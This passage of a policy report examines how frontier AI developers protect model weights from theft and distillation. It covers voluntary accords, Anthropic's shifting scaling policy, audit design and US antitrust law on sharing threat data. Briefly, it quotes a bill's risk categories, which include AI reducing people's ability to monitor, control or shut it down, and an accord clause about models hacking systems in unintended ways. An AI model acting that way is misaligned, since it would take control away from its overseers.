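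The rest is up to each company. It must choose the 20 people who may copy the weights, then vet and monitor them. It can borrow another firm's vetting criteria, but sharing suspicions about named employees would raise privacy and employment law problems. It must also keep its own keys, search its servers for stray copies, read its logs and respond to alarms at any hour. At SL4, RAND would also give the security team a veto over product decisions that might weaken protection, even commercially important ones. Only the company's managers can grant that veto, and they will want to overrule it when a launch is late.

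## Is there a common security standard, and does anyone check that companies meet it?

Rival AI developers have not agreed on a security standard precise enough for an auditor to test. They share RAND's five security levels as a vocabulary, they have made several joint promises that mention security in general terms, and each has its own policy. Apart from what the law requires, developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises, and no outside body regularly tests how well they protect their model weights and publishes the results.

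### Promises the companies made together

In July 2023 seven companies, including all six of the FMF's present members, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights, and to give access only to people whose jobs required it. An auditor could partly test the access promise by comparing the list of people with access against their job descriptions, but the company decides which jobs require access. The promise to invest specifies no amount, so almost any spending would satisfy it. Eight more companies made similar commitments that September. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the government described the commitments as interim measures until it could regulate.

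At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries repeated the promise to invest in protecting weights. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework, but they would need access to its systems to check whether it follows it. The Seoul signatories included Zhipu, which Anthropic later accused of distilling Claude. Zhipu's promise to protect its own weights did not cover distilling other companies' models.

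The FMF publishes advice on securing model weights, but a company can join without meeting any particular security level. An auditor could compare a member's practices with the advice, but a member that ignored the advice wouldn't be breaking any published rule.

The most recent joint text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports.

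The Accord mainly covers what models might do rather than model theft. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes all four promises. The companies will make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but none of the four promises mentions model weights or intruders. A company could still choose to include weight security among its controls.

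The promise of an outside audit is also weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company intends to let 2,000 employees copy the weights, the control is working as long as no one else can. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may still adopt more specific ones about theft.

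The table shows which of the seven largest American developers have taken part in each joint effort. The last column refers to a standards body that three of them are planning.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | FMF member | Accord 2026 | Planning a standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
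| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the Seoul commitments cover all seven, and they are among the vaguest on security. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, so an auditor who looked only at the signatories' own systems could miss copies of the signatories' weights on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

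### Plans for a standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies are modelling it on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

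In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, 李 lists SAFA's planned tasks, which include setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accrediting independent auditors, and specifying how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The last task could be very useful for weight security. For example, companies promised in 2023 to limit access to weights, and SAFA could specify the maximum number of people who may have access and a procedure for approving each one.

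However, the planners haven't decided who can join or whether SAFA will run tests itself. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Cohere, a smaller developer, has criticised the plan as a "cartel". For weight security, it wouldn't matter much if developers that publish their weights stayed out, but it would matter more if a company with a strong closed model did.

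### How Anthropic changed its own standard

For now, each company relies on its own framework, and the commitments differ between companies. A company normally sets its own thresholds, decides when a model has crossed one, and can rewrite the framework. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, along with a log of the changes, so outsiders can see how its security commitments have changed.

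The early versions were conditional commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that if a model exceeded certain capability levels, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, for example against weight theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

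Version 2.2 also narrowed the threats Anthropic had to protect against. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's set of protections for models that might help people build biological or chemical weapons. From 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Before that, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

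The timing looks bad, because a company has an obvious reason to relax a standard just before having to meet it. But if Anthropic couldn't stop a well-trained spy on its staff, it was better to admit that than to leave in place a promise it would break. The exclusion also makes ASL-3 hard to compare with RAND's SL3, despite the similar names, because SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

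It is also unclear who counts as an insider. Claude runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and some engineers at those companies may have access to the machines that hold its weights. If those engineers count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 may not cover theft by people who work for a competitor. A standard shared by rivals would have to address this explicitly.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't implement the required protections in time. RAND's SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

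Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists what the company plans to do and what it thinks every developer should do. The following parts concern model theft.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
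| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research; close monitoring of internal AI development | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on employees up to the chief executive |

In the second and third rows, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach a security level it doesn't itself promise to reach. Even SL4 may be too low for the third row. Anthropic writes that at that point, weight theft shouldn't significantly help even teams backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 isn't meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority.

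Anthropic explains the change by saying that one company can't make the world safe by itself. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. This argument is stronger against pausing alone than against tightening security alone. When Anthropic protects its weights, thieves can't get them, whatever its rivals do. But the public gains less if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, and strict security slows research, which a rival could exploit.

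Version 3.4 includes some conditional commitments. For example, if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Something close to SL4 could then become a real condition again. However, Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a commitment applies.

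Anthropic also says that developers wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights if they were all subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. That could make a common standard cheaper to meet, because each company could concentrate on fewer attackers. No longer treating rivals as threats would only be safe if outsiders checked compliance, since a rival's employees could still be bribed or act on their own.

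### What Anthropic has promised to do next

Since February 2026 Anthropic has put its detailed plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic claims to have met its goals, but it has redacted parts of the roadmap, which makes it harder for them to judge how demanding those goals are.

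The July date is also rather late. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. If the models progress that fast, they could cross Anthropic's own highest threshold several months before its main security deadline.

Anthropic has already delayed a second goal, an ambitious project to find out how its work would change under extreme security. It began the project in April, and in May it postponed the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and measured how much they slowed people down, but it hadn't focused on corresponding physical security. It still judged that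 it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal.

That may be a fair judgement, and the postponement might even have made the weights safer if the immediate improvements were worth more than the postponed work. But Anthropic set the goal, moved the deadline and judged for itself whether it had met the goal. It also says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. No company could honestly guarantee that, but completing projects is an easier goal to meet than stopping a particular kind of thief.

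### Who checks the claims?

Self-checking can work to some extent. In October 2024, Anthropic, to its credit, voluntarily reported several ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy, such as finishing one round of model tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A longer interval may well allow better tests, but an outside inspector would probably have asked for more evidence before agreeing to it.

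Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. For one of them, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without finding out whether an intruder could copy Claude.

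The other check is an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, which describe its security measures and come out every three to six months. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, get an almost unredacted report and publish their comments, including any disagreements. But Anthropic has to arrange a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for one.

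The public could learn from such a review whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound. It wouldn't replace a test of the systems, because the reviewers judge a report that Anthropic wrote. The policy requires them to be experts in evaluating models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but doesn't specifically require experience in breaking into computer networks. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, so it could give the security chapter to someone with that experience.

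Independent assessments mostly rely on what companies publish. GovAI's analysis usefully identifies promises that changed, but comparing two versions of a policy doesn't show whether either accurately describes the security of the company's servers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has graded developers in its AI Safety Index using public documents and companies' survey answers. This method doesn't verify their security either, so a developer with good security may get a worse grade than a less secure one with better documentation.

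Outsiders sometimes learn more about a company's security from accidents. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article in a security newsletter, describes three reported lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. The company misconfigured its publishing system and revealed information about its Mythos Preview model too early. It also accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched a restricted programme for using it.

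None of the three cases is a reported theft of weights, and using a model isn't the same as copying it. But the contractor case is relevant because the intruders apparently used access that Anthropic had granted to someone else. An outsider reading the company's rules for its own employees would have learned little about that risk. It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is less secure than its rivals, since a company can have fewer known incidents through better security, worse detection or less press attention.

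### What certification would need

A certificate would be a public statement by an independent assessor that a company met a particular standard on a particular date. It would mean little unless the standard specified what an assessor should find. For example, Anthropic's planned ASL-3 measures, published in October 2024 and described by the company as non-binding, would give people only temporary access to weights and require a physical authentication device, a written justification and another employee's approval each time. An assessor could check each of these requirements.

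An assessor could take a random sample of recent occasions when someone opened the weights and ask for the approvals. If 5% of approvals were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If only one in 1,000 were missing, the chance would fall to about 6%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find careless habits but is unlikely to catch a single thief. The assessor would also have to try to open the weights without approval, to see whether the system prevented it.

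An assessor would need to read logs, interview staff without their managers present, enter data centers and inspect the cloud companies that hold copies of the weights. Even the assessor's notes would be valuable to a thief. Certification would therefore work better with a few well-protected assessors than with many small firms competing for the work.

Who pays the assessors matters too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) discusses an American government scheme for testing models' cyber abilities, in which the director of the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper argues that nobody outside could catch mistakes. It proposes using government-funded research centers as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money, and leaving the final decision to government agencies. The same reasoning applies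 to weight security, though the proposal doesn't cover it. If SAFA's founding companies wrote the standard, chose the auditors and paid them, they could influence every stage of their own certification.

Assessors would also need penetration tests, in which a hired team tries to break in. The results depend heavily on the conditions. A team that starts outside the company with two weeks and a small budget simulates a different attacker from a team given an employee's account and six months. The standard therefore has to set the starting point, time and permitted methods for each security level.

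One failed break-in attempt isn't strong evidence that a company is secure. A team that would succeed in 30% of attempts would fail a single attempt 70% of the time, and five independent attempts in a row about 17% of the time. Repeated tests are better, although a team that uses the same methods each time may keep missing the same weakness. At SL5, no private team could fully imitate the attacker, so an assessor would also have to rely on design reviews and inspections. A certificate should expire after a fixed period or after a major change to the systems, such as a new data center, which gives attackers another place to steal from.

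Finally, failing to meet the standard has to have consequences. Under the Accord, a board committee makes sure that the company fixes any problems, but the companies' signed promises set no deadline or penalty. A certifying body could give a company 60 days to fix a serious weakness and withdraw the certificate if it didn't. Losing the certificate would matter if large customers, insurers or cloud companies required it in their contracts. Otherwise a developer might rather lose it than delay a release.

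A company might also do only what the test requires. If assessors count the people who can access the weights, managers may reduce that number and neglect the software those people use. People who know about recent attacks would need to revise the standard regularly, and developers shouldn't be able to get a requirement removed merely because they are about to fail it.

### Does publishing security details help attackers?

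Anthropic says it has redacted parts of its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. This concern is legitimate, because a list of unpatched weaknesses would help a thief, and even a correct description of the network could save an intruder weeks of work. If certificates showed that one company was at SL2 and another at SL3, a thief who wanted any good model would know which to attack first.

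An outside assessor can check a company's security without the company having to publish all the details. The assessor can give the detailed findings to the company and its board, and tell the public only which standard it used, when the tests took place and whether the company passed. The company could fix a serious weakness before anyone announced the failure. Attackers could still learn something from a missing certificate, but capable ones can often find weak companies anyway by testing their defences, which customers and the public can't legally do.

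Some details are also fairly safe to publish. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it planned to use decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders. A thief who knows this still doesn't know which files are fake and may spend longer checking, which gives the company more time to notice. The location of the decoys should stay secret. Similarly, a company can reveal that access requires two people's approval without naming them.

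Companies can find it impossible to prepare for a standard if too much of it is secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) discusses an unpublished American framework for reviewing new models before release. The framework reportedly requires models under review to be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and it may limit access by the developers' own staff. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether their models could be submitted or what submitting them would involve. Similarly, a frontier developer that couldn't read the security requirements in advance might build a facility that then failed the inspection.

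## Does antitrust law stop rivals from cooperating on security?

American antitrust law very likely allows AI developers to warn each other about attackers. The legal risk grows when they agree on how to respond, for example by refusing the same customer or holding back new models for the same period. Even companies that only exchange facts may hesitate, because their lawyers can't be sure what a court would allow. A bill before Congress would protect the exchange of information and some joint decisions. Several current and former antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption, but they said so in a debate about a different proposal, to slow AI development.

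### Which agreements are illegal?

The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the rule applies only where companies have agreed on something. If OpenAI reads in the news that Anthropic has banned a customer and decides on its own to do the same, it hasn't broken this rule. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from emails, meetings and conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

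Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because such agreements nearly always harm customers. These normally include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, and good intentions are no defence. Felstead gives the example of developers that agree not to undercut each other so that they can all pay for safety research. A court could condemn that agreement without considering the value of the research.

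Courts weigh most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason." They ask what the agreement is for, what effects it has, and whether it helps competition more than it harms it.

A benefit to public safety may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. AI developers could argue that cheap copying of their models leaves them less reason to invest in better ones, so preventing it eventually benefits customers. This argument is about competition rather than safety, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

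The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust suits, and the DOJ can also bring criminal charges. Businesses and individuals file most antitrust suits, according to an FTC statement that Felstead quotes. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Companies could therefore face lawsuits even when the federal government wants them to cooperate.

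### One suspicious account

Suppose a small software company, Larch, has an account with Anthropic. It sends tens of thousands of near-identical requests about programming, and Anthropic suspects it of collecting answers for another AI developer.

Anthropic could tell OpenAI that it suspects Larch and share Larch's payment card, network addresses and pattern of requests. OpenAI would then search its own records. It might find that Larch also had an account with OpenAI and close it, or it might conclude that Larch was only comparing models. The two companies would still compete for Larch's business, and each would decide for itself whether to serve it.

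*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) supports this kind of warning. Cement makers had told each other about builders who abused fixed-price contracts by ordering more cement than a job needed. The Supreme Court found no unlawful restraint of trade in sharing information that helped each seller avoid fraud. But Anthropic should leave out how much Larch spends and what discount it gets, because those facts would help OpenAI set its own prices without helping it recognise a distiller.

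Anthropic could also say that it has banned Larch and recommend that OpenAI do the same. A recommendation isn't an agreement, and OpenAI could ignore it. If OpenAI investigates and records its own reasons for a ban, it has good evidence that it acted independently. But if OpenAI and Google ban every customer that Anthropic names within minutes and without investigating, a plaintiff could argue that the three companies have an unwritten agreement. The argument would be stronger if their emails showed that each expected the others to follow.

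Finally, the three companies could agree that when one bans a customer, the others will too. This would be a joint refusal to deal, or boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said that even if the copying was unlawful, it wouldn't justify the boycott. AI developers who jointly refuse to supply copiers would have to explain why their case is different.

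Courts have since become more willing to weigh boycotts case by case. They mainly reserve outright condemnation for powerful companies that cut a competitor off from something it needs, but the leading developers could still fit that description, since some distillers compete with them. An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only customers who had given false identities and gave them a way to appeal. A joint ban could do a lot of harm if Anthropic was wrong about Larch. Even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts, and each of those customers would lose Claude, GPT and Gemini at once.

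Agreements to delay a release are riskier still. Just Security explains that developers might want one because a distiller needs access to only one of several similarly capable models, so a company that limits its own model to trusted customers achieves little unless the others do the same. But an agreement to hold back products looks like an output restriction. Felstead thinks a contract between developers to pause carries considerable risk, while a company that pauses independently faces little. If a law required the pause, the companies could obey it without violating antitrust law.

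A joint standard for protecting model weights is a smaller legal problem, because it doesn't by itself cut off customers or hold back products. Felstead notes that a federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees standards bodies case-by-case treatment when they develop standards. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the act gives only partial protection. A standard could still harm competition if the largest companies wrote requirements that only they could afford, then persuaded cloud providers to turn away everyone else.

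### What happened with cyber threats

Companies had similar fears about sharing information on ordinary hacking. In 2014 the DOJ and FTC acknowledged that lawyers were advising some companies against it. The agencies said in a joint statement that they did not believe antitrust law was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." According to Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' analyses, the statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not companies' prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

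The statement described how two federal agencies would use their powers, so it couldn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or help each other prevent or investigate attacks.

It is unclear whether the 2015 Act is still in force. MeriTalk reported that it was due to expire on 30 January 2026 after a temporary extension, and that Congress had left a longer renewal out of that year's defense bill. Congress probably extended it again, since the sponsors of the new AI bill wrote in July 2026 that current law allowed companies to share cyber threats. A company that wanted to rely on the Act would still need to confirm the extension.

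Even if the 2015 Act is in force, it covers the theft of model weights more clearly than distillation. An intruder who uses stolen passwords to reach model weights is an ordinary cyber threat, so companies could exchange the intruder's network address. A distiller, however, may have a paid account and simply break the rules for using it, and the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service. That exclusion might not cover business accounts, and the use of false identities or stolen keys would strengthen the case that the Act applies, but a careful lawyer would want something clearer.

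Companies also lost some general guidance in December 2024, when the DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines didn't mention frontier AI, but they included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one by July.

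### What the 2026 bill would protect

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, S. 5105. Members of both parties introduced a House version, H.R. 9914, on the same day. The bill lists six kinds of risk that companies could work on together:

- a hostile state, or an organisation it owns, controls or directs, steals, distills or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
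- AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security, health or safety;
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits a hostile state or an organisation it controls.

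The hostile states are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The bill explicitly counts copying weights and systematically querying a model to distill it as unauthorised access, so no one would need to argue about whether a paying customer counts as an intruder.

The bill doesn't cover every distiller, though. If Larch works for an American start-up or a European competitor, Anthropic would have to connect Larch's activity to another listed risk, such as help with cyberweapons. Chinese companies aren't automatically covered either. American agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but that doesn't show it directed them. Still, the bill refers to the "potential" for theft or distillation, so a company might not have to prove who was behind an account before sharing a warning.

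The bill contains two exemptions. The first lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so OpenAI could lend Anthropic its detection software or an investigator. The recipient must use what it receives for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, OpenAI might show Anthropic's warnings to its fraud team but not its sales staff.

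The second exemption lets companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They must first notify the head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the extent of the restriction, but they don't have to wait for approval.

Both exemptions require security to be the companies' exclusive purpose, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of what they do may have another purpose. This could be hard to show when companies act against distillation, because distillation also costs them sales. If an Anthropic manager wrote in an email that banning Larch would protect revenue, a plaintiff would show the email to a jury. The companies would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the required purpose. The bill also preserves private suits over any conduct that isn't exempt,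 so a company could spend years and a great deal of money on a case even if it won under the bill.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence. The bill also allows an injunction against companies that acted in good faith if their actions would probably increase the overall risk. For example, several developers might delay a model that hospitals and power companies need to find flaws in their own software. The delay might keep the model from distillers but leave the hospitals easier to attack.

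### Would the bill protect a joint ban?

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of the bill's sponsors, says that boycotts and price-fixing would stay illegal and that companies must notify the DOJ before "any coordinated action". The bill's text is less strict. It says that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts, but doesn't say this about the exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI. It also requires notice only for those agreements, not for exchanges of threat indicators.

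| Conduct | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a rival about a suspicious account | Very likely legal if the information is technical | Protected if security is the exclusive purpose |
| Recommending a ban | Probably legal if each company decides for itself | Probably protected on the same condition |
| Agreeing to ban the customer | Risky | Not protected by the information exemption; arguably protected by the delay exemption, after notice to the DOJ |
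| Agreeing to delay a release | Very risky | Protected after notice to the DOJ, if security is the exclusive purpose |

The entry for a joint ban depends on what it means to limit the "use" of AI. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to refuse Larch, they limit who can use their models, and they might do so to reduce a covered risk. On this reading, the delay exemption would protect the ban if the companies had notified the DOJ. But a court could decide that Congress meant restrictions on the technology itself, such as a later release date, rather than a blacklist of customers. Courts generally interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, and the sponsors' summaries would help a customer who argued that boycotts were still illegal.

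The exclusion of boycotts therefore might not cover joint bans, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on the delay exemption to protect one. The notice requirement also suits joint bans poorly. Distillers replace banned accounts quickly, so the companies couldn't notify the DOJ about each account. They would need a single notice for a standing arrangement, and it's unclear from the bill whether that would be specific enough.

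The bill would keep these notices secret. If the companies banned Larch by mistake, Larch couldn't use a freedom of information request to learn that they had told the DOJ about a joint arrangement. Congress could solve both problems by stating when companies may jointly refuse a customer and giving the customer a way to appeal.

The 2026 bill does seem to allow a wider exchange of information than the 2015 Act. The Act expressly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive planning. The bill omits the exclusions for customer lists and future planning. The first omission makes sense because a list of suspected distillers is partly a list of customers. The second is harder to justify, since developers could use information about each other's plans to avoid competing.

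### Where the bill stands

Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had nine sponsors and went to the House Judiciary Committee. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* listed no further action in the House by late August.

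On 13 July, ten days before they introduced the bill, Schiff and Banks had also tried a faster route by filing a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress normally passes every year. The Congressional Record (2026) includes most of the amendment. The amendment's delay exemption covered only exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating delays, while the later bill also covers agreements to delay. The amendment excluded boycotts in the same limited way.

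Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption is still in the legislation. AI companies were still asking for antitrust protection in October, which suggests they didn't yet have it.

### The dispute over an exemption

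Schnabel and Crane, who wrote the Just Security article, make the most detailed case for the bill. They are not neutral, since they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors' offices on this bill. They accept that current law presumably permits some sharing of information about AI security risks, but argue that researchers can't wait while lawyers analyse each conversation. They say a Google researcher who discovers a flaw that also affects Claude should be able to call someone at Anthropic that day, but in-house lawyers won't approve such calls in advance if the law is unclear. Smaller companies, they add, have less legal help.

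A company can ask the DOJ whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. The company can also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Schnabel and Crane say that both processes often take months. A distillation campaign may be over by then, but a company could still use these procedures to get approval for a permanent exchange of indicators.

Second, they argue that friendly officials can't protect a company from private plaintiffs or state governments. They are right, and triple damages make even a small risk of losing expensive. But Schnabel and Crane don't give an example of anyone suing companies for exchanging threat indicators, so it is hard to judge how likely a suit is. Guidance would also help more than they suggest, because although it doesn't bind courts, judges may find it persuasive in private and state cases, as Mondaq points out.

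Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption. In September he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning big companies may want rules that keep smaller ones out. His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous AI products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books." Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

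Stanley Woodward, who now leads that division, also thought existing law could accommodate such work. He said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance. The next head of the division may take a different view, though. In April, when Omeed Assefi was acting head, an interviewer asked him about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. He declined to discuss the case, but said "it's certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was also open to "creative solutions", but a company's lawyers would probably have paid more attention to his comment about monitoring.

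The timing of the September statements matters because on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its development of more capable models, and a debate followed about whether companies could legally coordinate this. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Objections to that request don't necessarily apply to warnings about stolen passwords. They are more relevant to the bill's delay exemption, which could protect some agreements to slow down.

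Assefi's predecessor, Gail Slater, supports the bill. In a statement in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks' office, she acknowledged that sharing information between rivals can harm competition, but called the exemption well crafted to minimise this. Google also supports the bill and says it would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks too, although the bill's text doesn't mention these.

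Critics fear that companies would use security as an excuse to act against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". For example, the largest developers could abuse a joint blacklist to cut off an aggregator. Aggregators are useful to distillers, but they also make it easy for honest customers to switch to a cheaper model. The developers could block one to keep those customers and truthfully say that some distillers had used it. The bill's exclusive-purpose test should catch this, but only if someone can find out the companies' actual motive.

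For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts with varied political views whether rivals should get special protection if they agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The survey is weak evidence against an exemption for sharing information, since the Chamber didn't ask about one.

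Schnabel and Crane agree with Kanter that some sharing of threat indicators is already legal, so the two sides are closer on this point than the public argument suggests. The agencies could reassure many companies by updating the 2014 statement to say explicitly that it covers distillers' accounts. They could do this much faster than Congress could pass a law. A narrow exemption for sharing information would add protection against private and state suits. The case for letting companies jointly delay their models is weaker, because customers could lose a lot if the companies misused that power.

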